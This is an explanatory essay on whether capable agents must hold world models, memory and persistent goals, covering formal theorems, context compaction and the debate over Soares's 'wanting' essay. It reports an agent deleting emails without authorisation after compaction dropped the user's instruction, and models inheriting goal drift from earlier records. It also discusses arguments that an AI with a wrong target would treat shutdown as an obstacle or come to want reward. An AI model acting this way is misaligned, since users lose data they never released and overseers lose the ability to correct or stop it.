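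The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. Suppose "up" has a one in 200 chance of breaking a wheel, which the robot can later get repaired. Over 100 tries, there is a 61% chance that the wheel never breaks, so even a perfect robot bets on "at most 0", and the investigator estimates the chance of a break as zero. An agent can therefore succeed at fairly deep goals without knowing about rare accidents, even though one such accident, such as an oven fire, may decide whether a bakery survives.

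δ is also hard to keep constant as goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect deterministic agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 at every depth. Suppose an agent does 99% as well as the best possible agent on each sub-goal, and these losses multiply. Its failure rate is 0.40 at depth 51 and 0.87 at depth 201. At the oily corner, the bound on the error rises from 0.13 at depth 51 to 0.14 at depth 201 and 0.39 at depth 501, so very deep goals guarantee less about this agent's world model than moderately deep ones.

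Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's competence on one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 squares, they used the true probabilities to identify which transitions an agent had learned accurately. When they put a key and a door at those transitions, the agent collected the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions it had not learned accurately, the agent often got stuck in loops. So an agent can complete a long task even if its model is badly wrong about places that its route avoids.

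### Goals that depend only on the next move

Theorem 1 guarantees nothing at n = 1, because its bound divides by zero. Theorem 2 shows that nobody can recover any transition probability from a myopic agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect.

For each set of target squares, a myopic robot only has to know which move is most likely to land it there. If all four moves have the same effect everywhere on the floor, they are equally good, so any list of best moves is correct, whatever the chance of reaching the shelf. You therefore can't work out that chance from the list. You can learn from it that "up" is at least as likely as "right" to reach the shelf, for example, but not whether "up" works 90% of the time or 9% of the time.

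If each whole reply counts as one action, Theorem 1 therefore does not imply that the thousand-request assistant has a world model. This limits the claim that general agents contain world models.

The relevant difference is depth, not horizon. A robot that moves at random and can't get trapped will eventually reach the oven, however many moves that takes, without knowing anything about the floor. The goals in the proof are more demanding because the robot has to commit to one outcome before it sees any results.

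### Testing the procedure on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the procedure, in which the agent bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures.

On the original storeroom floor, for example, "up" works nine times in ten. A perfect robot would rather bet on 21 successes in a row, which have a chance of about 11%, than on a single failure, which has a chance of 10%. It would not bet on 22 successes, because their chance is just below 10%. We can again infer the probability from the point at which the robot switches bets.

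With a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04. The error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of that depth.

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for average performance, which also covers agents that act partly at random.

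The experiment is weaker evidence that agents acquire world models without being designed to, because Richens and colleagues built their agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. They showed that the procedure, with access only to the policy, could recover a model they already knew was there. Asking deeper questions also eventually stopped reducing the error. For the agents with the most training, it was 0.032 at a depth setting of 100 and 0.031 at 600, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

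### Earlier theorems about regulators and causes

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is famous for a similar claim, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model of the environment.

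But a deterministic policy can choose the same action in every state. A shopkeeper who always keeps his door locked will have no customers, whatever the weather and whatever his rivals charge. His policy is deterministic and makes the number of customers predictable, but nobody could learn anything about the weather or his rivals' prices from it. The newer theorem avoids this problem because a policy that always made the same bet would fail on many of the goals.

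Theorems that derive beliefs from consistent choices, such as Savage's, have a different limitation. They show that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility under some model of the world, but the model need not be accurate. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own theorem instead compares the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

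In a related result from 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged environment.

The theorem about goals requires an agent to know what its actions lead to, but not how the things it observes at the same moment affect each other. For example, the temperature inside a bakery's oven and the number on its display rise and fall together. If none of the baker's actions affects one without the other, he can predict both and achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the heat drives the display or the display drives the heat. But if someone fits a faulty display, the baker has to know that the bread depends on the heat.

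### Agents that act at random or can't see where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. It allows agents to choose their actions partly at random and to see only part of the state.

For agents that act at random, he requires a failure rate below 0.5. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin on every bet and win half the time on average, which is always at least half of the best achievable chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below 0.5, the investigator can still recover the probabilities, though less precisely. At the oily corner, with 25 tries and δ = 0, his bound on the error is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent.

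Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original proof required. A bet on exactly 50 successes in 100 tries covers every order in which they could occur, which is about 10²⁹ alternatives. He proves that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. For deterministic agents, his error bound also falls faster than Theorem 1's.

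His extension to partly hidden environments is more surprising. Suppose the robot's camera breaks and every square looks the same. The robot can still choose the better bet on its first move and then drive around at random. It will eventually try "up" from the corner enough times, without knowing that it was in the corner, and it will win the bet with the same probability as a robot that can see.

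This works because the goals refer to the robot's true position and set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that an agent might not need to know the true probabilities if the goals referred only to what it could observe. He also suggests that the result might fail if agents lost credit for taking too long.

The goals in the original proof therefore test prediction more than skilful movement. A robot with an accurate table of probabilities could pass every test even if it could not navigate. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all composite goals, including many that require skilful movement, but the proof does not use those goals.

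A good bakery manager may have the opposite strengths, running the business well through a difficult year but betting badly on how many of the next hundred passers-by will be wearing hats. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to her because she isn't competent at every goal it covers. Lu and colleagues' approach fits her better because it requires accurate knowledge only where a task depends on it, and she presumably knows quite well how customers respond to prices.

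Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains the information. The policy could be a giant table that lists an action for every history and goal. An investigator could work out the transition probabilities from this table, although nothing in it predicts or plans. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not show how an agent uses its world model.

### Where the goal comes from

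Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues instead use a policy and its goals to find the world model. The investigator must therefore choose the goals, and the procedure can't reveal what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

The procedure also requires the agent to take up many unrelated goals. The robot has to bet on the oily corner, then on a different square, and so on across the whole floor. A robot that ignored these requests because its only goal was to reach the oven would fail the theorem's test of competence. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a general agent needs a fixed final objective, unless that objective is something like doing whatever it is currently asked to do.

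The result's bearing on task persistence is less obvious. An agent that succeeds at a goal of depth 201 has certainly kept going, but its policy receives the goal again at every step, along with the full history. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar setup, in which someone provides the task and it stays fixed for the whole episode.

This does not show that an agent must hold on to its goal, as the bakery run by a different temporary worker each day illustrates. Suppose each worker finds two sheets of paper on the counter, one with the instruction "keep the bakery solvent until December" and the other with a complete record of events so far. If every worker knows the trade and makes the right choice for the day, the bakery will probably survive the year. The workers need to know a lot about flour, ovens and customers, which is the kind of knowledge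 Theorem 1 concerns. But none of them has to remember the goal overnight, because the sheet is still there in the morning.

If someone took the goal sheet away in June, we could not use the theorem to predict what the next worker would do. She might carry on with the plan, bake whatever she liked or go home. The bakery as a whole keeps pursuing the goal only as long as something keeps reminding the workers of it. In an AI system, the harness could do this by repeating the user's instruction before each step. An agent without such help has to keep track of the goal and its own progress, which requires memory as well as a model of the world.

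## What a general agent must keep in memory

Richens and colleagues give their agent its complete history at every step, so they don't have to consider what it could safely forget. Most agents keep only part of what they have seen. Suppose a relief baker is sent to one of two branches of the same bakery. The kitchens look identical, and the oven dials don't show their units. One dial is in Celsius, so bread needs a setting of 230, and the other is in Fahrenheit, so bread needs about 450. A sign at the front door gives the unit. At the oven, she can't see anything that identifies the branch, so she can bake well at both only if she remembers what the sign said.

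In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Their agent starts in one of several environments without being told which, but it receives its goal before every action. It acts only on that goal and its memory, which is whatever it keeps from its history. For a given goal, two histories that leave it with the same memory therefore lead to the same probability of each action.

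The theorem covers pairs of environments that meet two conditions. First, any agent that does nearly as well as possible must be likely to pass through the same state in both, as the baker must come to the oven. Second, the good actions at that state must be incompatible: no action is good in both environments, and every good action beats every action that isn't good by at least a fixed amount, the value gap. The agent may forget other differences. The baker wouldn't need to know which branch she was at if only the speed of the taps differed, or if a single oven setting made decent bread at both.

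### How far the memories must differ

The proof starts from the cost of a mistake. An agent that chooses badly at the shared state loses at least the value gap, reduced by discounting because the loss comes late. If the agent's total loss is small, it can't make this mistake often. In each environment, the probability of a bad choice at the shared state is at most:

η = ε / (ρ × γ^t × g)

Here ε is the optimality error, the most by which the agent's expected reward falls short of what an agent that knew the environment could get. ρ is a lower bound on the probability that the agent reaches the shared state, t is the step at which it arrives, γ is the discount factor, and g is the value gap.

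The baker must set the dial to 230 with probability at least 1 − η₁ at the Celsius branch and at most η₂ at the Fahrenheit branch. The oven looks the same and the goal is the same, so only her memory can produce the difference. The distributions of her memory at the two branches must therefore differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂ in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

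Suppose ρ is 0.9, γ is 0.99, the value gap is 1 and the optimality error is 0.1. If the agent reaches the shared state at step 50 in both environments, η is about 0.18 in each, and the memories must differ by at least 0.63. If both environments are equally likely, someone who can read only the agent's memory could then identify the right one at least 82% of the time.

At step 100 the bound falls to 0.39, and from step 150 it is zero. By step 200, an agent that chose by coin toss at the shared state would lose only about 0.06 in expected reward, within its allowance of 0.1. Discounting makes the loss so small that an agent can forget the environment and still count as nearly optimal. How long the theorem requires an agent to remember something depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted. If γ were 0.999 instead, the bound at step 200 would be 0.73.

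### A fork where "up" may mean "down"

Yamin and colleagues built a small gridworld to illustrate the theorem. A corridor of four squares ends at a fork, with one three-square arm going up and another going down. The "up" and "down" actions work normally in one environment and are swapped in the other. The agent always sees its position and which end it should reach. It gets 1 for reaching the correct end and nothing for the wrong one, loses 0.01 per move, and has 50 moves. Nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped, but the agent can find out by stepping into an arm and seeing which way it went.

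Six kinds of agent trained for 5,000 episodes each, with eight runs per kind. Recurrent agents carry an internal state from one step to the next.

| Agent | Knows whether the controls are swapped? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | 0.19 |
| Last three observations and two actions | No | 0.88 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | No | 0.75 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | No | 0.78 |
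| No memory | Yes | 1.00 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | Yes | 0.78 |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always pressing the same button at the fork. It did worse because training pushed it in opposite directions there, and it often dithered or went back down the corridor until its moves ran out. The recurrent agents' failures probably have little to do with missing information, since the one with information about the controls did no better than the one without it.

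Yamin and colleagues also used a simple classifier to try to identify the environment from the agents' internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent they tested. On later visits, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the three agents with memory that had to discover the controls, and 50% of the time for the agent without memory.

This experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. An agent can't know about the controls when it first reaches the fork, so it can't come close enough to an informed agent for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't cover later visits either, because an informed agent would have no reason to return to the fork. The experiment also requires very little memory. Three observations are enough, and every further move along an arm shows again whether the controls are swapped, whereas a baker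 who has to remember a sign from the morning until the afternoon gets no reminders.

### Judging memory by bets

Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion by turning predictions into two-way bets. Each test has a fixed sequence of actions and a possible result. The agent bets on whether the result will occur, the actions follow, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best achievable rate, and the failure rate in Richens and colleagues' theorem is defined the same way.

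Suppose a batch of dough has a 75% chance of doubling in size within an hour. A baker who always bets that it will double wins 75% of the time. If she makes the wrong bet with probability w, she wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, so her regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best win rate, is two thirds of w. A regret of 0.05 means w is 7.5%. The margin of this bet, the distance between the probability and one half, is 0.25. When the margin is larger, betting wrong lowers the win rate more, so the same regret allows even less probability on the wrong side.

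Nayebi assumes only a limit on average regret across many tests. If the average is 0.05, the probability that the agent faces a bet with a margin of at least 0.25 and chooses wrongly is at most 7.5%. If only half of the tests have such a margin, the agent could be wrong on up to 15% of those. The limit allows any number of mistakes on nearly even bets. A baker who always bets the wrong way on a result with a 51% chance has a regret of only 0.04.

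To keep its regret low, an agent must usually distinguish histories that end with the same observation but call for different bets. Suppose a baker has two bowls of dough that look alike, one made with fresh yeast and the other with old yeast, which gives the dough only a 25% chance of doubling. If her memory is the same for both bowls, she must bet the same way on both, and her regret averages one third over the two whatever she does. An agent whose regret averages 0.05 over such pairs can therefore confuse them, on bets with at least this margin, in at most 15% of cases. The same reasoning applies to lasting conditions. If a supplier switches to weaker yeast for the winter and the right bets reverse, a baker with low regret must keep track of which yeast she has.

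Nayebi judges each bet from the moment the agent makes it, so he doesn't discount a mistake because it comes late. A distinction that matters only at step 200 counts fully if the tests include step 200. But he stresses that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks, and no such theorem can show that it must keep a distinction its goals never test. For example, a baker whose employer cares only whether the dough rises may forget who delivered the yeast, but she would have to remember if the employer also expected her to return bad yeast.

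### When the goal is stated only once

Both theorems assume that the agent receives its goal whenever it has to choose, so neither shows that an agent must remember its goal. The proof by Yamin and colleagues still works, though, if the goal is what the agent must remember. Neither they nor Nayebi draw this conclusion, but it requires only a small change to their set-up.

Suppose a bakery owner tells the baker at six in the morning to make either "rye for the hotel" or "wheat for the school", then leaves. At noon the baker must choose between two flour bins. To do well under both instructions, she must usually open the rye bin on hotel days and the wheat bin on school days. The bins look the same on both kinds of day and nobody repeats the order, so the difference in her choice has to come from her memory. The same bound applies as before, with two goals in place of two environments. With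 the earlier numbers, if she reaches the bins at step 50, her memory on hotel days must differ from her memory on school days by at least 0.63.

The conclusion fails if the two goals never need different actions at a shared state, or if a mistake there makes almost no difference. It also fails if the agent can tell the goal from what it currently observes. For example, a baker who finds half-mixed rye dough on the bench can carry on without remembering the owner's instructions.

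She also needs to remember only the parts of the goal that her choices depend on. She could reduce the order to "left bin at noon" and forget about the hotel. But if the left bin is empty, she has to know why the hotel wanted rye. Wholemeal wheat would do if the chef just wanted a dark loaf, but not if a guest can't eat wheat. An agent that has to handle more obstacles has to remember more of the goal.

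The argument also applies to an order to stop. If the owner calls at ten and cancels the rye, and nothing in the kitchen changes, the baker can respond correctly at noon only if she remembers the call. A capable agent needs to keep track of what its goal is and whether that goal is still in force.

This supports the claim that general competence needs task persistence, provided that the range of goals includes long ones stated only once. The support is partial because an agent can remember a goal without pursuing it, just as the baker could remember the whole order but go home at eleven without finishing it.

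The argument doesn't support the claim that a general agent needs a fixed final objective. Once the loaves have left for the hotel, the baker can forget them, and she will do better the next day if the new order has replaced the old one in her mind. An agent that always had the same objective wouldn't need this kind of memory, because it would have no second goal to confuse with the first.

Bengio and colleagues also connect goals with memory, but by definition rather than by proof. They hold that a goal-directed agent makes an arbitrary choice about what to value and needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice. One of their examples is a chess program that prefers winning to losing. Its designer can build that preference into the code, so the program doesn't have to store it between moves. An agent needs to keep its goal in memory only when the goal can vary and nobody keeps supplying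 it.

They propose to make AI safer by removing this state. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that an answer is true, and would carry nothing over from one question to the next. But they acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. They also point out that a language model with no training in following instructions can act in a goal-directed way if someone includes the goals in its input before each action. The persistent state they describe can therefore lie outside the model.

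### Goals kept outside the agent

People often store information in their surroundings so that they don't have to remember it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe this mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an agent made some other observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page when she stops. When she later sees the fold, she knows she has had that page open before. They prove that if a history of observations contains an artifact, one can leave out at least one observation from that history and still predict the next one equally well.

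Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. With the shortest path marked on the floor, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 on an unmarked floor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the marked path also shows the agent where to go. They report evidence of the same effect in another experiment, in which the path formed as the agent moved around.

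A slip of paper pinned above the flour bins would store the goal for the baker, as the goal sheet on the counter did for the temporary workers. The argument about goals that are stated once would then apply to the combined system of baker and slip, or of language model and harness.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the harness usually has the model summarise its work so far, deletes the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the shortened text as the agent's new internal state, since the model no longer sees anything the summary leaves out. A goal that the user stated once can therefore be lost during compaction. The method in *RECAP* (2026) avoids this risk by keeping the user's original task in full after every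 compaction and adding the summary to it.

Agents can also recover a good deal from their own files. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models on long jobs such as rebuilding a program that they could run but whose source code they couldn't see. For the two models with the largest context windows among those that compacted regularly, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the scores. Salle and colleagues explain that the objective in such tests never changes and that the agent's progress stays on disk, where the agent can reread it.

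The rules for the job did not survive as well. The program task prohibited copying the original, using the internet and deriving a solution from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This fits Nayebi's point about tests, since a score that measures only whether the program works gives an agent no reason to retain a rule about how to write it.

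An agent that loses an instruction can do damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 28 of those 30. The inbox was the same whether or not the user had given permission, so the agent needed a record of the conversation to know whether it could delete anything.

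When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. An agent can therefore have an instruction in its context and still not follow it. In a wider test, they inserted instructions into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. A separate program that picked out such instructions and attached them to the summary preserved over 90%.

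Outside records can also mislead an agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language models traded shares for an imaginary hedge fund and were told to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to this goal well when pressured to abandon it. But when they continued from a record of work by weaker models that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. A temporary worker at the bakery could make the same mistake if she found the owner's instructions beside a month of notes from colleagues who had ignored them.

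## The argument that long tasks require persistent wanting

Memory alone doesn't explain why an agent carries on with a task, since a baker can remember the whole of the morning's order and still go home before finishing it. In November 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed an explanation in his essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The essay starts from two common observations about the AI models of the time, that they were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that they didn't seem to want anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

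Soares uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour, not a feeling. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, whatever they thought was going on inside it. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Flint defines an optimising system in much the same way.

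The argument has three premises:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed at such tasks reliably, an agent must aim at the same target again after each obstacle.
3. Aiming at the same target again, whatever the obstacle, is wanting that target in the behaviourist sense.

If all three are true, an agent that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants something.

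A simple calculation supports premise 2. Suppose a bakery manager meets 20 serious obstacles in a year. After each one, she has a 95% chance of returning to the work of keeping the bakery solvent and a 5% chance of leaving it permanently for another project. The chance that she is still working on solvency at the end of the year is only about 36%.

Soares puts his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. The title mentions only a correlation, and he allows that an agent can want things to a greater or lesser degree. But he also writes that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting things to a greater degree. He calls the point almost tautological, and its critics mostly complained that it was either a tautology or false.

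### Which tasks force an agent to re-aim

One reader accepted that the argument applied to planning but doubted that it applied to design. A manager has to respond to events, but a model might design a rocket in a single pass, as it answers a question. Human engineers would then build a prototype, find out what their specification had left out, and ask for another design.

The same reader described a reply he associated with Yudkowsky. Engineers get to a good design by trying an idea, seeing it fail and trying another, and this has the same structure as getting round obstacles in the world. A designer who rejects ten wing shapes has returned to her target ten times, even if she did it all at her desk. But the reader thought it increasingly plausible that a large enough network could learn to produce good designs without this process. Even if it can't, the designer needs to keep her target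 only until the drawing is finished, because the engineers who test prototypes for the next three years do the rest of the re-aiming.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned another of Soares's examples, a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. A writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and plant hints while writing the earlier chapters. Christiano asked which of those steps was supposed to be hard. The series may take years, but the notes let the writer do much of the work as shorter tasks.

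A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop someone from turning over the board. Either the program counts as wanting to win, in which case wanting in this sense doesn't help us predict how an AI will behave in the real world, or it doesn't, in which case an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

Soares had already accepted the first of these options, since he treats chess as a limited case of wanting. This seems right, but it means that an agent's wanting is always relative to a range of obstacles. The chess program can cope with any legal move but nothing else. The argument therefore shows only that an agent wants its target relative to the kinds of obstacle its tasks contain. For a bakery manager, those include late deliveries, broken ovens and a rival across the street, but not necessarily the owner's decision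 to close the shop.

### Asking only for the next action

One idea for avoiding the problem is to have a system that only answers questions write a complete plan for the year, which somebody else then carries out. In the same discussion, a commenter quoted an earlier reply by Soares to this idea. A plan for a large and chaotic world has to cover every way that events might turn out, so it soon becomes too big to write. Ten surprises that can each go four ways require more than a million branches. Some surprises also force the planner to rethink the problem, and she would have to do that rethinking in advance, even for events that never happen. Keeping a reasoner at work to deal only with what does happen takes much less work.

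But a system can reason about how to achieve a goal without having that goal. Christiano imagined asking a system which action would produce the most X, and getting good answers. To test whether the system wants X, he would ask the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it may simply be good at predicting the consequences of actions.

Suppose a bakery owner phones an adviser every morning to ask what she should do that day to stay solvent. An hour later, her rival asks the same adviser how to put her out of business, and gets equally good advice. The adviser adapts his answers to every new obstacle, but he isn't pursuing either outcome himself. The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem is like him because it receives its goal again at every step.

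Defenders of Soares replied that the whole arrangement still wants something. They granted that the adviser alone does not, but argued that the owner, the adviser and the telephone together form a system that keeps returning to solvency. The same is true of a language model together with its harness, since the harness can store the goal. Christiano accepted that one may define wanting this way, but thought that people were then inferring too much from it. He argued that the case for AI being dangerous depends on wants that people can't control, whereas the owner of this system can change what it wants by asking a different question.

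One defender answered that Soares had claimed only that capable systems want things, not that their wants are hidden or uncontrollable, and that people should settle these questions one at a time. This is a fair reading of the title, but it reduces the conclusion to a much weaker claim, that any system which reliably reaches a target despite many obstacles has something in it that keeps it directed at the target.

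### How far an outside manager can replace persistence

One commenter used companies to argue that a system can achieve long-run goals even if the parts doing the work don't want them. Another replied that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy their own bosses. The first agreed, but doubted that anyone had to want anything long-term. A clerk who cares only about this week's review can still be useful to a manager who cares about the next five years.

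The same commenter described how a developer might train an AI like this. The AI works towards an objective six months away. Every hour, a person rates its recent actions by how good they seem for that objective, and training uses only these ratings. This AI would be more likely to aim for actions that its reviewer approves of than for the result in six months. The commenter left open how much worse it would perform. The alternative, training on the final results of long tasks, is expensive because each result takes so long to arrive.

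Persistence can come from outside the worker, but only from someone who can tell when the work has gone off course. In the earlier calculation, the bakery's manager drifts off after 5% of obstacles, so on her own she is still on target after 20 obstacles in 36% of years. If the owner checks on her after each obstacle and catches nine drifts out of ten, that rises to about 90%. If the owner understands the business poorly and catches only one drift in ten, it rises only to 40%.

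This is also where the outside-manager objection is most vulnerable. One reply predicted that as problems become more complicated, developers will leave more of the obstacles to the AI system because that is more efficient. A person who has to approve every step slows the work down and may not understand it well enough to judge it. But this prediction is about what developers will choose to build, and it doesn't show that a general agent without persistent wants is impossible.

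### Three readings of "wanting"

Much of the disagreement comes from three readings of the conclusion, which differ in what does the wanting and for how long.

| Reading | Example | Do the premises support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants its target during one task | A manager works towards solvency until 31 December, then leaves | Yes, if the agent itself does the re-aiming |
| The surrounding system wants the target | An owner telephones an adviser every morning | Yes, but the model inside may want nothing |
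| The agent has wants that carry over between tasks | A manager goes on trying to get rich whatever job she is given | No, because they don't cover what happens after a task ends |

The premises imply that an agent must return to the same target after an obstacle, but not that it must keep that target in its next task. A commenter accused Soares of confusing the ability to pursue goals with having a goal. People can pursue almost any goal for as long as they like, but that doesn't mean their whole lives serve one objective. Likewise, an assistant that tries hard to do whatever its user asks need not have a larger plan of its own.

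A defender replied that people usually answer questions for the sake of some further goal, and that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have further goals too. That may be true of people, though it is disputed whether a single objective governs even a human mind. For AI, the defender assumed what was in dispute. Another commenter described tools as agents with conditional preferences. A calculator, for example, reliably produces the right sum for any numbers entered, but has no preference about anything outside the calculation. Building it into a larger machine that pursues outcomes in the world does not change the calculator itself.

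### Wanting something other than the assigned task

Soares's second claim is that an agent can learn to achieve a goal X by wanting something other than X. He admits he gives even less argument for this than for the first claim. His example is human evolution. Our ancestors wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and people with these wants tended to leave more descendants. An alien observer might have concluded that humans were trying to have as many descendants as possible, until humans invented birth control. Soares expects an AI to end up similarly, with a tangle of wants that went along with success in training rather than the exact goal its developers had in mind.

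This claim affects how to read Christiano's example. One of the replies noted that Soares agrees an agent can plan for X without wanting X. An adviser who helps both the owner and her rival shows that he needn't want either outcome, but he may still want his fee.

The second claim is also in slight tension with premise 2. Suppose a bakery trains an apprentice by rewarding high takings, and he comes to want long queues. The two go together until a batch of bad pies brings a long queue of people demanding refunds. If a task involves many kinds of obstacle, an agent with the wrong target will probably meet one where pursuing that target no longer serves the assigned goal. It can still succeed if it understands that completing the task is a way to get what it wants, just as an apprentice who wants to inherit the bakery would deal with the refunds promptly.

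Christiano expects a system that earns high reward across a wide range of situations to want the reward itself, something that consistently goes along with reward, or something that reward consistently helped it to get during training. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent in general, and doesn't think it has much to do with long tasks. On his account, even the thousand-request assistant could come to want high ratings, though each of its tasks ends with a single reply.

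A reader asked Christiano whether this was a stronger version of Soares's position. It is stronger in one respect, because an agent that wants reward would keep wanting it from one task to the next, and Soares's three premises don't establish that wants persist in this way. If they do persist, Christiano's account suggests looking for the cause in the variety of situations rewarded in training, as well as in the length of the tasks.

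Soares concludes from his two claims that an AI that has become very good at removing obstacles, and has the wrong target, would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This follows only if the agent keeps its target when someone withdraws the task. A manager with task persistence in the sense used so far stops when the owner cancels the job, but Soares's definition makes no exception for cancellation. The concern has some practical basis. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence helps long-running models with hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to take actions that people don't want.

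In a December 2024 review of the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that one can't separate the good news from the bad. Someone worried about AI may be relieved that models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, while an investor sees the same fact as a fault to fix. But he listed three ways the shutdown problem might not follow. An AI could want to finish its task and also want to act with integrity, and act on the second want when the two conflict. Its developers could design the first want so that turning against them never looked attractive in new situations. Or they could keep people in the loop and not build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. He doubted the practicality of the second option, and he voted against including the essay in a review of the year's best posts, partly because it discussed none of the three.

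### Staying on track across long chains of inference

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, explains the difficulty of long tasks differently. He argues that language models lack real agency because they lose focus across long "inferential distances", meaning the number of new ideas that separate an agent's current view of its task from what it knew at the start. He says an agent must stay on target even when it can no longer describe the task simply in terms of the patterns it memorised at the start.

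Suppose a baker's loaves keep collapsing. By ten, she has found that this happens only in the back oven. By noon, she knows the cause is four old trays that she usually puts there. By three, she has worked out that the trays are warped, so the dough lies thicker at one end, and the thick end needs longer to rise. She is now deciding whether the extra time would spoil the thin end of the loaves on tray three.

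Nothing has interrupted her, and she has been investigating for less than a day, but her current question would have meant nothing to her at breakfast. She might answer it correctly and still not solve her problem, because she needs bread she can sell, and the quickest way to get it may be to buy four new trays. To see this, she has to remember every step that connects the warped tray to selling bread.

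The length of a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty, because longer tasks usually, but not always, involve longer chains of inference. A night watchman who checks the same door every hour for a year can do the last check with what he knew on the first night. On Ruthenis's account, his job should be easier for an AI than the baker's afternoon.

He also separates two failures that Soares treats together. A manager who drifts off into another project has stopped aiming at her target. The baker who spends the evening on tray three is still trying to fix her bread, perhaps very stubbornly, but she has lost track of how her work serves that aim. An agent can therefore want its target in every ordinary sense and still fail at a long task, so persistence is at most necessary, not sufficient.

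A written reminder helps less with this second kind of failure. If the baker falls ill partway through the job, her replacement can read "make bread we can sell" on the goal sheet, but the replacement can't tell how tray three relates to that goal unless somebody has also written down the reasoning in between. The baker can't choose well which findings to record unless she already understands how they fit together. A long job is much easier to pass on if every step needs only general knowledge of baking, because a new worker can take over after a few minutes with the notes.

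Ruthenis's account also challenges the outside-manager objection. The adviser on the telephone can choose the next action only if the owner can explain where things stand. When explaining takes longer than doing the work, it makes more sense for whoever is doing the work to keep track of the goal as well. This gives a reason to expect the model to do its own re-aiming on some tasks, including some short ones.

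### Predictions about long tasks and lasting goals

AI models complete much longer tasks than they did in November 2023, so some of the predictions in the discussion should be testable by now. The broadest version of Soares's claim can't be tested. If any system that reliably gets past obstacles to a target counts as wanting it, then more capable systems want more by definition.

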